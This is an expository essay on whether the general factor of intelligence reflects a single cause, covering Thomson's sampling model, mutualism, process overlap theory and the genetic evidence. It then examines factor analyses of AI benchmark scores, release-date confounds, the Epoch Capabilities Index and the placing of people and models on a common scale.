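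The argument applies to any table of positive correlations, including one computed from AI systems' benchmark scores. In 2004 Wim Krijnen proved a similar result for hierarchies of factors, so the g that Carroll placed above the narrower abilities is also guaranteed to appear.

The first factor often accounts for a large share of the variance, though this is not guaranteed. For *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), the statistician Cosma Shalizi had a computer generate a thousand tables of correlations between five imaginary tests, picking each correlation at random between 0 and 1. A single factor accounted for 47% of the variance on average. With correlations between 0 and 0.5, it accounted for 29%. Shalizi puts the usual figure for real intelligence tests at around a third.

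So Gould was right that the size of the first factor is poor evidence of a common cause. But Shalizi built his random tables to have only positive correlations, so they don't explain why real tests correlate positively. He suspects that psychologists create this pattern by accepting a new test only if it agrees with the old ones. That may exaggerate the pattern, but it can't fully explain it, because Spearman found it in school marks that nobody had selected for the purpose, and Thurstone found it when he was looking for independent abilities. Shalizi himself accepts that almost any battery of tests of mental abilities, skills and knowledge will show it.

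### Thomson's hundred abilities

Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that positive correlations between test scores don't require a common cause. Suppose that people have 100 mental abilities, all equally variable and uncorrelated with one another. Each test draws on 50 of them, picked at random, and a person's score is the sum of those 50.

Suppose each test score is the sum of 50 abilities chosen at random from a hundred independent ones. Two tests will share about 25 abilities, so their correlation will be about 25 ÷ 50 = 0.5. With ten tests, the first principal component has a variance of 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 out of a total of 10, or 55%. Yet none of the abilities is general, and the chance that even one of them appears in all ten tests is about 9%.

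The result depends on how many abilities a test uses:

| Abilities per test | Shared by two tests | Correlation | Variance of first component, ten tests | Abilities used by all ten tests, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9 | 0.3 | 37% | 0.0006 |
| 50 | 25 | 0.5 | 55% | 0.1 |
| 70 | 49 | 0.7 | 73% | 2.8 |

The top row is close to what researchers see in practice. *Pathfinder* cites an analysis of more than 460 datasets in which the average correlation between different mental tests was about 0.30, and the first component accounted for about 40% of the variance.

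Shalizi simulated a less tidy version with 11 tests, the number in a widely used adult IQ test, and a pool of 500 abilities that any test could draw on. For each test, the program picked a random number of abilities from the pool (between 1 and 500) and added a random number of abilities that only that test used. This made 2,766 abilities in all, each independent of the others. He gave 1,000 imaginary people random levels of each ability, calculated each test score by adding up the abilities that test used plus a little noise, and ran a standard factor analysis on the scores.

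In this run, one factor accounted for 47.8% of the variance, compared with an average of 29% over a thousand repetitions. All 11 tests loaded on that factor at 0.4 or more. A statistical check did not reject the hypothesis that a single factor explained the correlations, even though only three abilities were common to all the tests.

Shalizi didn't offer his model as a theory of the mind, and says its main problem is that it makes g too strong. His artificial scores pass a test for having just one factor, whereas real IQ scores fail it because scores on similar tests, such as verbal or spatial ones, also cluster together. Tredoux (2025) reports in *A Gaggle of g's* that Thomson also denied that his model described how the mind physically works.

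Van der Maas and colleagues list other objections to the sampling theory, which Jensen and Hans Eysenck had raised. If tests correlate because they sample many of the same abilities, broad and complicated tests should load most heavily on g, but some very narrow tests load heavily too. Repeating a list of digits forwards and repeating it backwards seem closely related, but they correlate only modestly, while some tests with no obvious connection correlate highly. Brain injuries sometimes cause very specific losses, but under Thomson's random overlap we would expect general ones. These objections count against random sampling from one pool, but they don't justify inferring a single cause from the correlations.

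### Abilities that help one another grow

Van der Maas and colleagues proposed a mechanism called mutualism, in which abilities start out unrelated and come to correlate because each helps the others develop. For example, better short-term memory helps a child learn better strategies, which in turn let the child use that memory more efficiently. They compare the mind to a lake. If some lakes had cleaner water, more plants and more kinds of fish than others, a factor analysis would find a general "lake factor", but biologists would look for ways the species support one another.

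Their equation for the growth of ability x₁ is

dx₁/dt = a₁x₁(1 − x₁/K₁) + a₁x₁ × (M₁₂x₂ + M₁₃x₃ + …)/K₁

Here a₁ is the speed of growth, K₁ is the level the ability would reach alone, and each M is how strongly another ability helps it. Growth stops when x₁ equals K₁ + M₁₂x₂ + M₁₃x₃ + …, the ability's own limit plus the help it gets.

In the main simulation there are 16 abilities, the limits average 3, and every M is 0.05. A person whose limits are all 3 reaches 12 on every ability, because 12 = 3 + 0.05 × 15 × 12. If one limit is 4 instead, that ability reaches 13.1 and the other fifteen also rise, from 12 to 12.2.

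Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people whose abilities helped one another develop. The limits on those abilities were unrelated, but the abilities correlated at about 0.5, and one factor fitted the data well. A simulation of a more traditional g, in which abilities did not help one another but their limits correlated at 0.5, gave almost the same results. With neither help nor related limits, the correlations were close to zero. When abilities helped others in their own group more than those outside it, the simulation produced a hierarchy like Carroll's.

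Mutualism also fits a pattern that theories of g have largely left unexplained. Children's test results in the first three years barely predict their results at 18, but the predictions improve steadily through childhood, as in the simulation. This is only modest support, since tests for babies involve quite different tasks from later tests.

A weakness of the model is that it gives realistic correlations only when M, the strength of the help, falls in a fairly narrow range. For 16 abilities that help each other equally, its equation gives a final correlation of 0.14 if M is 0.03, 0.51 if M is 0.05 and 0.87 if M is 0.06. If M is above about 0.067, growth never stops. The simulation used 0.05, which was an arbitrary choice.

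### A shared bottleneck

Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory is closer to Thomson's idea, and Burgoyne et al. (2022) call it a modern sampling theory. But in this theory, the overlap between tests isn't random. A test of vocabulary or mental rotation uses processes specific to words or shapes. Many tests also use executive processes, which people need to keep a goal in mind, control their attention and suppress a wrong answer. Different tests use different executive processes, but tests use executive processes much more often than specialised ones, so scores correlate.

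One example is a number series that begins 2, 4, 8 and offers 9, 12, 14 or 20 as the next number. Most people think of 16, which isn't an option, so they have to suppress it and find another rule, such as adding 2, then 4, then 6, which gives 14. Although the question looks numerical, someone who knows plenty of arithmetic can still get stuck on 16.

The theory multiplies the chances of success, so strength in one kind of process can't offset weakness in another. Suppose someone has a 90% chance of handling the words in a question and a 50% chance of keeping track of what it asks, which is an executive process. The chance of a correct answer is 0.9 × 0.5 = 45%, and perfect verbal ability would raise it only to 50%. Executive processes therefore act as a bottleneck. This would also explain why correlations between tests are stronger in some groups than others. In groups where executive processes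 often fail, those failures determine most of the results on every kind of test.

In Kovacs and Conway's theory, specific abilities cause test scores, and g is a result. They point out that brain damage can impair spatial ability and leave verbal ability intact, or the reverse. If a person used one general ability for both, an injury couldn't lower only one of them. This is a good argument against a single all-purpose ability, but a weaker one against Jensen's version of g, because abilities that share a common influence can still be damaged separately.

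### What a total score would still measure

An overall score can be useful under any of these models. In Thomson's example with 50 abilities per test, the total of the ten tests correlates at 0.95 with the sum of all 100 abilities. Even with no general ability, some people have more of the abilities in the pool than others, and they tend to get higher totals. A second set of ten tests from the same pool would have essentially the same general factor, although the two totals would correlate at only about 0.91. Thomson's model would therefore also produce the almost perfect agreement between batteries that the Minnesota study found. That agreement undermines Shalizi's claim that factors from different batteries will agree only by luck.

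Thomson saw no conflict between his theory and mental testing. According to *An intelligent Scotland*, his one-room research group in Edinburgh distributed more than a million tests in one year. Kovacs and Conway (2019) recommend keeping IQ and interpreting it as an index of specific abilities. Shalizi, the harshest critic, accepts that general IQ tests can be better than nothing when there is no valid specialised test.

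He doubts that prediction shows anything more. He suggests that a score combining IQ, physical fitness and good looks would probably predict success in life better than IQ does, yet nobody would think it measured a single thing. This seems right. An employer can use a test without knowing why it works, but a school that wants to raise children's scores needs to know whether to work on one thing or on many.

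### Genetic evidence for a common cause

The strongest evidence for a common cause is that the same genetic differences affect many abilities. A genetic correlation measures how far the same genetic influences affect two traits, and would be 1 if the influences were identical. *Genetics and intelligence differences* gives an average correlation of about 0.3 between different mental tests, but genetic correlations typically above 0.6. Heritability by itself proves little. Shalizi points out that the sum of a person's height and blood fat level is meaningless but still heritable, because both parts are.

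Twin studies offer another way to test for a single cause. If genes and upbringing affect test scores only through g, both should produce the same pattern of correlations across the tests. Panizzon, Vuoksimaa and colleagues (2014), in *Genetic and Environmental Influences of General Cognitive Ability*, compared several models on data from twins. A model with g above narrower abilities fit best, and they estimated that g was 86% heritable. This result favours a common cause over a loose collection of influences. It is less decisive against mutualism, because in that theory an advantage in one ability spreads to others in the same way whether it came from genes or from school.

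*A general dimension of genetic sharing across diverse cognitive traits* (De la Fuente, Davies and colleagues, 2021) used DNA data from the UK Biobank, a large health study, to analyse seven cognitive tests, with about 11,000 to 332,000 people per test. The average correlation between test scores was 0.23, and the average genetic correlation was 0.53. A genetic general factor accounted for 58% of the genetic variance overall, but its share for each test ranged from 9% for reaction time to 95% for a task that involves alternating between numbers and letters in order.

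Thomson's model can match the average genetic correlation. If each of the 100 abilities has its own genes and all are equally heritable, two tests that share half their abilities also share half their genetic influences, so their genetic correlation is 0.5. Measurement error lowers the ordinary correlation but not the genetic one, which explains part of the gap between them.

The effects of individual stretches of DNA are harder to explain with Thomson's model. A variant that works through a common cause should affect every test in proportion to the test's loading on g, while a variant that affects one of Thomson's abilities should affect only some tests. De la Fuente and colleagues found 30 regions of the genome linked to the genetic general factor, and only 3 of them departed significantly from the proportional pattern. Another 21 regions departed from the pattern but had no significant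 link to the factor.

The 27 regions that fit support a common cause but don't prove it. The search picked out regions with broad effects, so it isn't surprising that many looked general, and small departures are hard to detect. A gene might also influence many separate abilities directly, for instance by affecting how nerve cells grow. De la Fuente and colleagues say their discoveries alone can't determine what causes the positive correlations. *Distinguishing specific from broad genetic associations between external correlates and common factors* (2025) gives another reason for caution. Two reasoning tests had stronger genetic links with education than a single factor predicts, and allowing for this cut the link between education and the general factor from 0.44 to 0.29.

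### What would decide between them

More test scores of the usual kind probably won't show whether the general factor has a single cause. *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009) updated Thomson's model and found that it could compete with Spearman's on equal terms. *Measuring mental capacity* (2013) fitted both models to data and concluded that they are "statistically indistinguishable", although they imply radically different accounts of how the brain works. Some versions of mutualism are also equivalent to a factor model. Others, such as one in which each ability helps only the next in a circle, are not, so data could rule them out.

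In notes on *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model*, Shalizi suggests looking at people's true score profiles, meaning their scores without random error, rather than at correlations. If one factor produced everything but the error, people's true profiles on ten tests would lie along a single line. With more abilities than tests, they could lie anywhere. But Spearman also allowed each test a stable specific ability, which would scatter the profiles even if there were a general factor.

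Changing one ability and watching the others would be more informative, because the theories make different predictions:

| Theory | If training raises one ability for good | If a gene variant affects scores |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | Other abilities stay the same | Many variants affect every test in proportion to its loading |
| Thomson's sampling | Only tests that use the ability improve | Each variant affects only some tests |
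| Mutualism | Other abilities improve later, by less | Each variant affects one ability most and the rest a little |
| Process overlap | Training attention control helps on most tests, training vocabulary on few | Variants for executive processes have the widest effects |

To confirm that the general factor (g) has a single cause, researchers would need to find something measurable in people that accounts for most of g and raises scores on every kind of test when it improves. The condition of the brain's white matter, the wiring between its regions, is one of the better candidates, but Kovacs and Conway put its share of the variance in g at only 10%. Van der Maas and colleagues treat the failure to find such a cause as support for alternatives like theirs. That support is limited, because a cause can exist before anyone has learned to measure it.

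The explanations could also all be true. Kovacs and Conway's model allows for white matter and mutualism as further sources of g. A training experiment could show how much each contributes, but it would have to follow children for years, because under mutualism the benefits to other abilities build up as a child develops.

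## Do AI systems have a general factor?

AI developers can run experiments that psychologists can't, such as building the same model in several sizes, or giving one version extra training, and then repeating the tests. Thousands of language models also have scores on the same benchmarks. Since 2023, researchers have analysed these scores with the methods that Spearman and Thurstone developed for people, treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test.

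Models that do well on one benchmark nearly always do well on others. That guarantees a general factor, as it does for people, so finding one isn't informative in itself. How large it is and where it comes from are more useful questions.

### Three factors or one?

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks. The models dated from 2020 to early 2023 and included several versions of GPT-3. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. The researchers extracted three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension (33% of the variance), predicting the next word of a text (31%) and reasoning (17%). The three-factor model fitted the data poorly, which is unsurprising with barely more language models than tasks, but a second statistical method grouped the tasks in much the same way.

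Models that had gone through instruction tuning, which is extra training in following instructions, tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on predicting text (−0.50). This pattern is hard to explain with a single ability. The tuned and untuned models also differed in other ways, so the tuning may not have caused the differences in scores.

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) used a much larger sample. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-copies until 591 remained. The 12 tests covered arithmetic, common sense, reading, and subjects such as law and medicine. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. A general factor accounted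 for 66% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac had expected four narrower abilities beneath it, as in theories of human intelligence, but found only one, which combined knowledge and reading.

They suggest that the correlations are higher than in people partly because the scores contain less random error. Many of the tests have hundreds of questions, and a model doesn't get tired. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. The narrow range of tests, which included no spatial tasks, may also have raised the correlations, although even the verbal parts of a standard human IQ test correlate with each other at only 0.55 to 0.60.

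These two results conflict less than they seem to. Burnell and colleagues rotated their factors, which can spread one general factor across several, and their three factors correlated with one another at 0.22 to 0.51. With an average correlation of 0.56 among 27 tasks, the first component before rotation accounts for at least (1 + 26 × 0.56) ÷ 27 = 58% of the variance, the share that a simple average of the standardised scores would capture.

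Ilić and Gignac left open whether their factor reflects intelligence or achievement. An intelligence test should present unfamiliar problems, but a model may have learned the material for all 12 tests during training. They therefore called the factor "artificial general ability". In Chollet's terms, the tests may measure skill rather than the ability to acquire it.

### The choice of benchmarks

The research group Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank AI models (its description of the method gives 15). The median rank correlation, which compares the order of the models instead of their exact scores, was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, such as a coding test and a mathematics test. A benchmark therefore typically predicts how models rank in other categories almost as well as it predicts how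 they rank in its own.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham ran a principal component analysis on benchmarks created since 2023. The first component accounted for about half of the variance. The second was borderline under parallel analysis, which compares each component with those in random data of the same size. It separated models that are good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, from models that are good at vision and advanced mathematics. Burnham's colleague recognised the pattern as "Claude", Anthropic's family of models. Versions of Claude took the top five places on this component, and GPT-5 was at the other end. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, so the component probably reflects the company's priorities.

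Other recent studies mostly report larger first components. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on 10 standard benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. The paper concludes that many benchmarks measure the same thing. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports a figure of almost 70%, with up to three components larger than chance would produce.

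The figures are highest for the narrowest sets of tests. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) tested 10 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, and the first component accounted for 95% of the variance. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) examines MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects, and estimates a correlation of 0.965 between models' ability in science and technology and their ability in the other subjects. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested creativity in six domains and found that one factor accounted for 81.5% of the variance. Controlling for reasoning ability lowered this only to 77%, though a single measure of reasoning is unlikely to capture everything that models have in common.

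| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Share of variance, first factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* | 10 | 23 cybersecurity tasks | 95% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | Six domains of creativity | 81.5% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 standard benchmarks | 75% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 text-only tests | 66% |
| Epoch AI (Burnham) | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks since 2023, including vision and agentic tasks | About 50% |

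This pattern makes sense because similar tests correlate more strongly, but it is only suggestive, since the studies also used different models and methods. Burnham, for example, had to estimate many missing scores from those of similar models.

The number of factors also depends on the rule for counting them, as Zhu (2026) points out in *One Capability or Many?*. Parallel analysis is strict and often keeps only one factor. A common alternative keeps every factor that accounts for more variance than a single test does. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) relied partly on that rule to identify eight skills from 60 models and 44 benchmarks.

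The ADeLe Team, a group of researchers who rate tasks by the abilities they demand, thinks factor analysis also suits AI poorly because it detects only abilities in which the test-takers differ. All leading models now write fluent English, so fluency cannot appear as a factor, even though it would have astonished researchers in 1995. An ability that every model lacks cannot appear either. Among people, the structure of abilities stays fairly stable from one generation to the next, but a new generation of AI models can arrive within months and change which abilities vary.

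### Removing the effect of release dates

Most studies of AI pool models released years apart, so benchmark scores can correlate just because they all rose over time, as in Gould's cheese example. Epoch AI warns about this in its own data, where one benchmark covers models from 2019 to 2025. Models released that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark.

Krakauer (2026) tried to separate the two effects in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, using published scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. Only 42% of the model-benchmark combinations had scores, because old models were never tested on new benchmarks and developers stop reporting old ones. Eight benchmarks had enough models in common to compare, and all 28 pairs were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.82.

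His main battery had five benchmarks, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, short programming tasks and PhD-level science. Nineteen models had scores on all five. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance, and the second for 7%.

Release date alone accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance in each benchmark. If it accounted for 60% in all five, and the benchmarks had nothing else in common, any two would still correlate at √0.6 × √0.6 = 0.6, and the first component would account for (1 + 4 × 0.6) ÷ 5 = 68% of the variance. A large general factor can therefore appear even if, among models released in the same month, scores on one benchmark don't predict scores on another.

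Krakauer removed the trend by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and keeping only how far each model scored above or below the line's prediction for its release date. All ten correlations remained positive, with an average of 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. So release date inflates the general factor, but most of it remains after the correction.

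He also divided the models into periods short enough for the trend to matter little.

| Models released | Benchmarks | Number of models | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| All dates | 5 | 19 | 90% |
| All dates, trend removed | 5 | 19 | 77% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 5 | 7 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 5 | 7 | 77% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 4 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 4 | 7 | 80% |
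| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 4 | 64% |

The "fall" in Krakauer's title is the decline in the lower half of this table. He attributes the peak to every company following the same recipe at the time, which was larger models and more data. Later, companies specialised, and some models learned to reason at length before answering.

The 64% is not useful evidence about a general factor, because it comes from only four models. Four models can differ from one another in only three independent ways, so even if their scores on the four benchmarks were unrelated random numbers, the first component would account for a little over 60% of the variance on average. The figure is therefore compatible with no general factor, but also with a strong one, because four models are too few to estimate a correlation with any precision. Krakauer says that the two-factor structure he sees in this period "cannot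 be confirmed statistically".

The fall from 92% to 77% on five benchmarks has better support, but each figure still comes from just seven models. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.9 among seven models is consistent with a true value anywhere from about 0.46 to 0.99.

Rising scores could also explain part of the fall. The average score on these benchmarks rose from 59% in the earlier period to 80% in the later one. When most models answer nearly every school arithmetic question correctly, the small differences left between them are largely noise, which lowers correlations. This is another case of restriction of range. Krakauer describes how benchmarks become worse at separating models as scores approach the maximum, but he still calls the decline "real architectural divergence". Both could have contributed.

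His further argument for specialisation relies on negative correlations that his method produces by itself. When he subtracted the first component from the models' scores, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, and he took this to mean that models improve in one area at the expense of another. But the first component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so each model's five remaining scores must add up to about zero, and a model above zero on one benchmark must be below zero on another. Five quantities that vary equally and always add up to zero correlate at −0.25 on average, so his result isn't evidence of a trade-off. The positive correlations that remained between competition mathematics and PhD-level science (0.59) and between school arithmetic and programming (0.53) are more informative.

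### What the corrections leave in

Krakauer lists several ways in which a sample of models differs from a sample of people. Removing the trend and dividing the models into periods address only one of these differences, that newer models are better at everything.

Another reason that scores on different tests rise together is that developers train their models on largely the same text from the internet. A company that gathers more of this text, or filters it better, improves its model at history, chemistry and grammar at the same time. Two models released on the same day can differ in this way, so correcting for release date doesn't remove the effect.

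Developers also know which benchmarks customers and journalists look at, and they work to raise their models' scores on all of them before a release. If some companies have more money for this than others, their models will do better across the board, and scores on different benchmarks will correlate even if training for one does nothing for the others. Pupils' marks would correlate in the same way if some parents hired a tutor for every exam subject.

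The general factor also depends on the choice of benchmarks. In Krakauer's set of four benchmarks, the direction of the first component hardly changed as he added models in order of release. When he included a benchmark of PhD-level science, adding one model, DeepSeek V3, shifted the direction by about six degrees. When he added a harder general-knowledge test, its scores had a correlation of only 0.04 with those on the programming benchmark. A set of short programming tasks and difficult exam questions would therefore have shown a much weaker general factor, although few models had been tested on both.

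*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 53 models and 56 benchmarks, raises a possibility that Krakauer doesn't discuss. Several benchmarks use the same language model to mark answers. If that model gives higher marks to a certain style of writing, models that write in that style will score higher on all of those benchmarks.

### A larger sample from 2026

Zhu's study, from August 2026, covers far more models. It uses scores that the company Artificial Analysis had published by 6 July 2026. The company ran every benchmark in the same way, which avoids comparing figures from different developers' reports. The sample contains 421 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting, and 96 had scores on all 12 benchmarks. The average rank correlation was 0.79, and the first component accounted for 79% of the variance.

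Zhu then extracted three factors. The first accounted for 74.5% of their combined variance, and 59.6% after an adjustment for release date. These figures leave out variance specific to single benchmarks, so they aren't comparable with the percentages above. The size of the drop is uncertain, with a 95% interval running from a rise of about 5 points to a fall of 33. With only one configuration per model, the share fell from 90% to 66%. Both results are consistent with Krakauer's finding that the factor shrinks but doesn't vanish.

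Zhu also examined whether benchmarks of paid work, such as GDPval, measure something distinct. They don't form a separate factor under the strict counting rule. As a second test, Zhu hid one work benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. The plain average of the others accounted for 77% of the variance in the hidden scores, and three factors accounted for 81%, so separate abilities improved the prediction only a little. With other statistical methods that fitted the data less well, the plain average predicted better than the factors.

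Zhu concludes that a table of models released months apart ranks them largely by release date, while buyers usually have to choose between models available at the same time. GPT-6 Astra and the other leading models of late 2026 came out after Zhu collected the scores, and no published factor study seems to cover them yet.

### Size, training and a possible common cause

For people, nobody has found a measurable property that accounts for most of the general factor. For language models, size is an obvious candidate. It is usually counted in parameters, the numbers a model learns during training. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, size correlated at 0.54 with the general factor, and the gains were steepest up to about 10 billion parameters. They also cite an experiment in which Google researchers trained the model PaLM 2 at four sizes and tested each on 27 benchmarks. Performance rose with size,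 though not at the same rate on every test. Psychologists lack this kind of evidence, in which researchers change one property and measure how scores on many tests respond.

Kearns argues that a dominant factor in such data is largely a stand-in for model size. He analysed 19 sets of reasoning and language tasks and found a factor that accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. When he controlled for size, the average correlation between tasks dropped from 0.64 to 0.48. That is a substantial drop, but it leaves most of the correlation unexplained by size.

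He also proposed a model with two factors of similar size (41% and 36%) instead of one dominant factor. Unlike the usual analysis, it ties abilities to the AI system's size and rescales the scores so that differences near 0% and 100% count for more. The rescaling seems to have split the dominant factor, because rescaling without including system size gave nearly the same result (41% and 37%). In Zhu's data, however, a similar rescaling made the first factor larger. The size of the general factor evidently depends on technical choices that have no single right answer.

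Even if size is a common cause of higher scores, it needn't work through a common ability. A bigger model might have one better mechanism that it uses for everything, or simply room for more separate skills. Burnham calls the corresponding possibilities "deep" and "contingent". In a deep world, developers can only improve a single ability, which raises every score. In a contingent world, the abilities are unrelated, and developers improve them one by one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look nearly the same in either world, just as Thomson's hundred abilities produce the same correlations as a single cause.

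Burnham thinks the Claude pattern is slight evidence for the contingent view. If one ability governed both agentic coding and advanced mathematics, Anthropic's work on coding should have made its models exceptional at mathematics too, but it did not. Developers also spend heavily on specialised training data for particular industries, which would be a waste if general improvement worked as well. But he accepts that the evidence is weak, and that specialised training may also improve performance on other tasks.

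He suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and that no developer has trained for, then checking whether scores on it follow the general factor. Haznitrama and colleagues come close to this with puzzles adapted from psychological tests. Across ten models, the average score on their puzzles correlated at 0.86 with the average on standard benchmarks, which suggests that the factor extends beyond the familiar tests. But scores on one type of puzzle, in which models complete a pattern of shapes shown as an image, correlated at only 0.09 with the standard benchmarks. Psychologists regard this type of puzzle as one of the best measures of reasoning. The low correlation could mean that the factor does not extend beyond what developers train for, or that the models had trouble reading the images. The sample is also too small to tell, because with ten models a true correlation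 of 0.5 could plausibly produce a figure that low.

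## Can people and machines be placed on one scale?

The factor studies of AI compared models only with other models. A claim that a model is more or less intelligent than most people needs a scale that covers both. To build one, researchers must combine results from different tasks, and the rule they use can reverse the order of two systems, even when both are AI models.

Suppose system A scores 95 on a mathematics test and 40 on a vision test, while system B scores 70 on both.

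| Rule | System A | System B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tests count equally | 67.5 | 70 | B, narrowly |
| Mathematics counts double | 76.7 | 70 | A |
| Only the worst test counts | 40 | 70 | B, by a wide margin |

A ranks above B only when mathematics gets more than about 55% of the weight. A laboratory that needs proofs and a hospital that needs help with X-rays could agree on all four scores and still rank the systems in opposite orders.

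Real systems can also rank differently on different measures. According to OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, the model beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on most of the benchmarks with scores for both, including very hard mathematics (97.6% to 87.8%). But Fable scored higher on the overall index from the company Artificial Analysis, 65.7 to 61.2.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI lets the data set the weights. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks by fitting a curve for each one, which gives the score to expect from a model of a given capability:

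expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

This is Rasch's model with benchmarks in place of single questions, plus a slope that determines how quickly scores rise around the 50% mark. A computer searches for the combination of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduces the known scores. Two models released years apart may have no benchmark in common, but the index can still compare them because models released in between have scores on both the old benchmarks and the new ones.

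The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI chose them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150. As with IQ, ratios between scores are meaningless, but differences are supposed to be meaningful. If a gain of 10 points takes a model from 20% to 50% on some benchmark, its odds of success quadruple, from 1:4 to 1:1. The next 10 points quadruple the odds again, which raises the score to 80%, and another 10 raise it to 94%. On a steeper benchmark the factor would be larger, but it would still be the same for every 10 points. In this sense, Epoch AI regards going from 100 to 110 as, in theory, just as impressive as going from 140 to 150.

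A 2026 essay, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that these equal steps come from the model rather than from anything about AI. On the usual curve, a rise from 27% to 50% is one unit of capability and a rise from 50% to 88% is two. Other curves can fit benchmark scores just as well. Statisticians also use two lopsided curves, and the second rise is 1.4 times as large as the first on one and 2.7 times as large on the other.

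The essay's next objection is that people design benchmarks to separate the models available at the time. If progress slowed while new benchmarks covered ever narrower ranges of ability, the index could keep rising in a straight line. The fitting procedure can rule this out only by assuming that every benchmark's curve has the same shape.

Even a perfect scale for answering benchmark questions would not measure capability. The essay compares AI with football. Zinedine Zidane was better than an average professional, who is better than a child in a playground, but no unit measures the gaps between them. Running speed has a unit and helps footballers, but a player who runs 10% faster isn't 10% better at football.

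These objections do little to weaken the index as a ranking, since the essay itself finds that index values correlate at about 0.97 with the models' plain ranks. They are a bigger problem for claims about speed, such as the claim that AI improved twice as fast this year as last. The evaluation group METR measures AI agents' "time horizon", the length of task they can complete, based on how long a person would need. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points went with roughly a doubling of this time horizon. Progress that forms a straight line on the index therefore forms an exponential curve in time horizon. Physicists eventually developed a theory that favours one scale for temperature, but nobody has such a theory for capability.

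### Adding people to the index

The index ranks only AI models. In August 2026 a group of researchers rebuilt it with nine groups of people as extra test-takers, from average adults to committees of experts. This was difficult because people and models find different benchmarks hard. Most people solve nearly all the abstract puzzles in the earlier ARC benchmarks, but score close to chance on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions at PhD level. Many models do well on GPQA but poorly on the puzzles. A scale with one capability per test-taker and one difficulty per benchmark can't reproduce both patterns, because it works only if everybody finds roughly the same benchmarks hard.

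To keep a single scale, the researchers had to leave out eight benchmarks that people find easy. This improved the fit but made the comparison between people and machines worse, because people do best on those tasks.

They therefore gave each test-taker four abilities and let each benchmark draw on them in different proportions. They named each ability based on the benchmarks that depended on it most: fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long tasks with many steps) and "legacy QA" (older question-answering tests). This version predicted scores that the researchers had held back much better than the single scale did.

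The best models of that summer beat every human group on the science axis, about matched skilled generalists on long tasks, and had probably passed the average person but not the experts on abstract puzzles. The science result is less impressive than it sounds, because skilled generalists scored 22% on the hardest GPQA questions, where guessing gives 25%, and every model on that axis since 2023 beat the human groups. The researchers think these benchmarks mostly reward recall across a whole field.

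The four-axis picture also depends heavily on assumptions. Only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark had a score, so repeated runs produced different axes until the researchers added the assumptions that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new versions of a model tend to improve on old ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, and in those runs the best models were still below the average person on abstract puzzles.

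### Uneven ability

In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the same mismatch within individual AI systems, which solve some problems superbly and fail on others that look almost the same. Researchers at Apple added irrelevant remarks to school arithmetic problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The smaller kiwis still count, so the total is 190. All the models did substantially worse on problems with such additions. Those models are now old, and newer ones may be less affected.

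Mitchell holds that one skill often predicts similar skills in people but not in AI. This can be true even though the factor studies find that models that do well on one benchmark nearly always do well on others. Those studies compare models with one another, while Mitchell compares what a model can do with what we would expect of a person who had some of the same skills.

| Test-taker | Puzzles | Science |
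|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 20 | 40 |
| Model 2 | 40 | 60 |
| Model 3 | 60 | 80 |
| Person 1 | 80 | 20 |
| Person 2 | 90 | 40 |
| Person 3 | 100 | 60 |

The two scores correlate perfectly among the three models and among the three people, so one number per test-taker would be enough within either group. When all six are combined, the correlation falls to about −0.1. Model 3 scores higher than everyone else in science but lower than every person on puzzles, so its place in a combined ranking depends on how the two scores are weighted.

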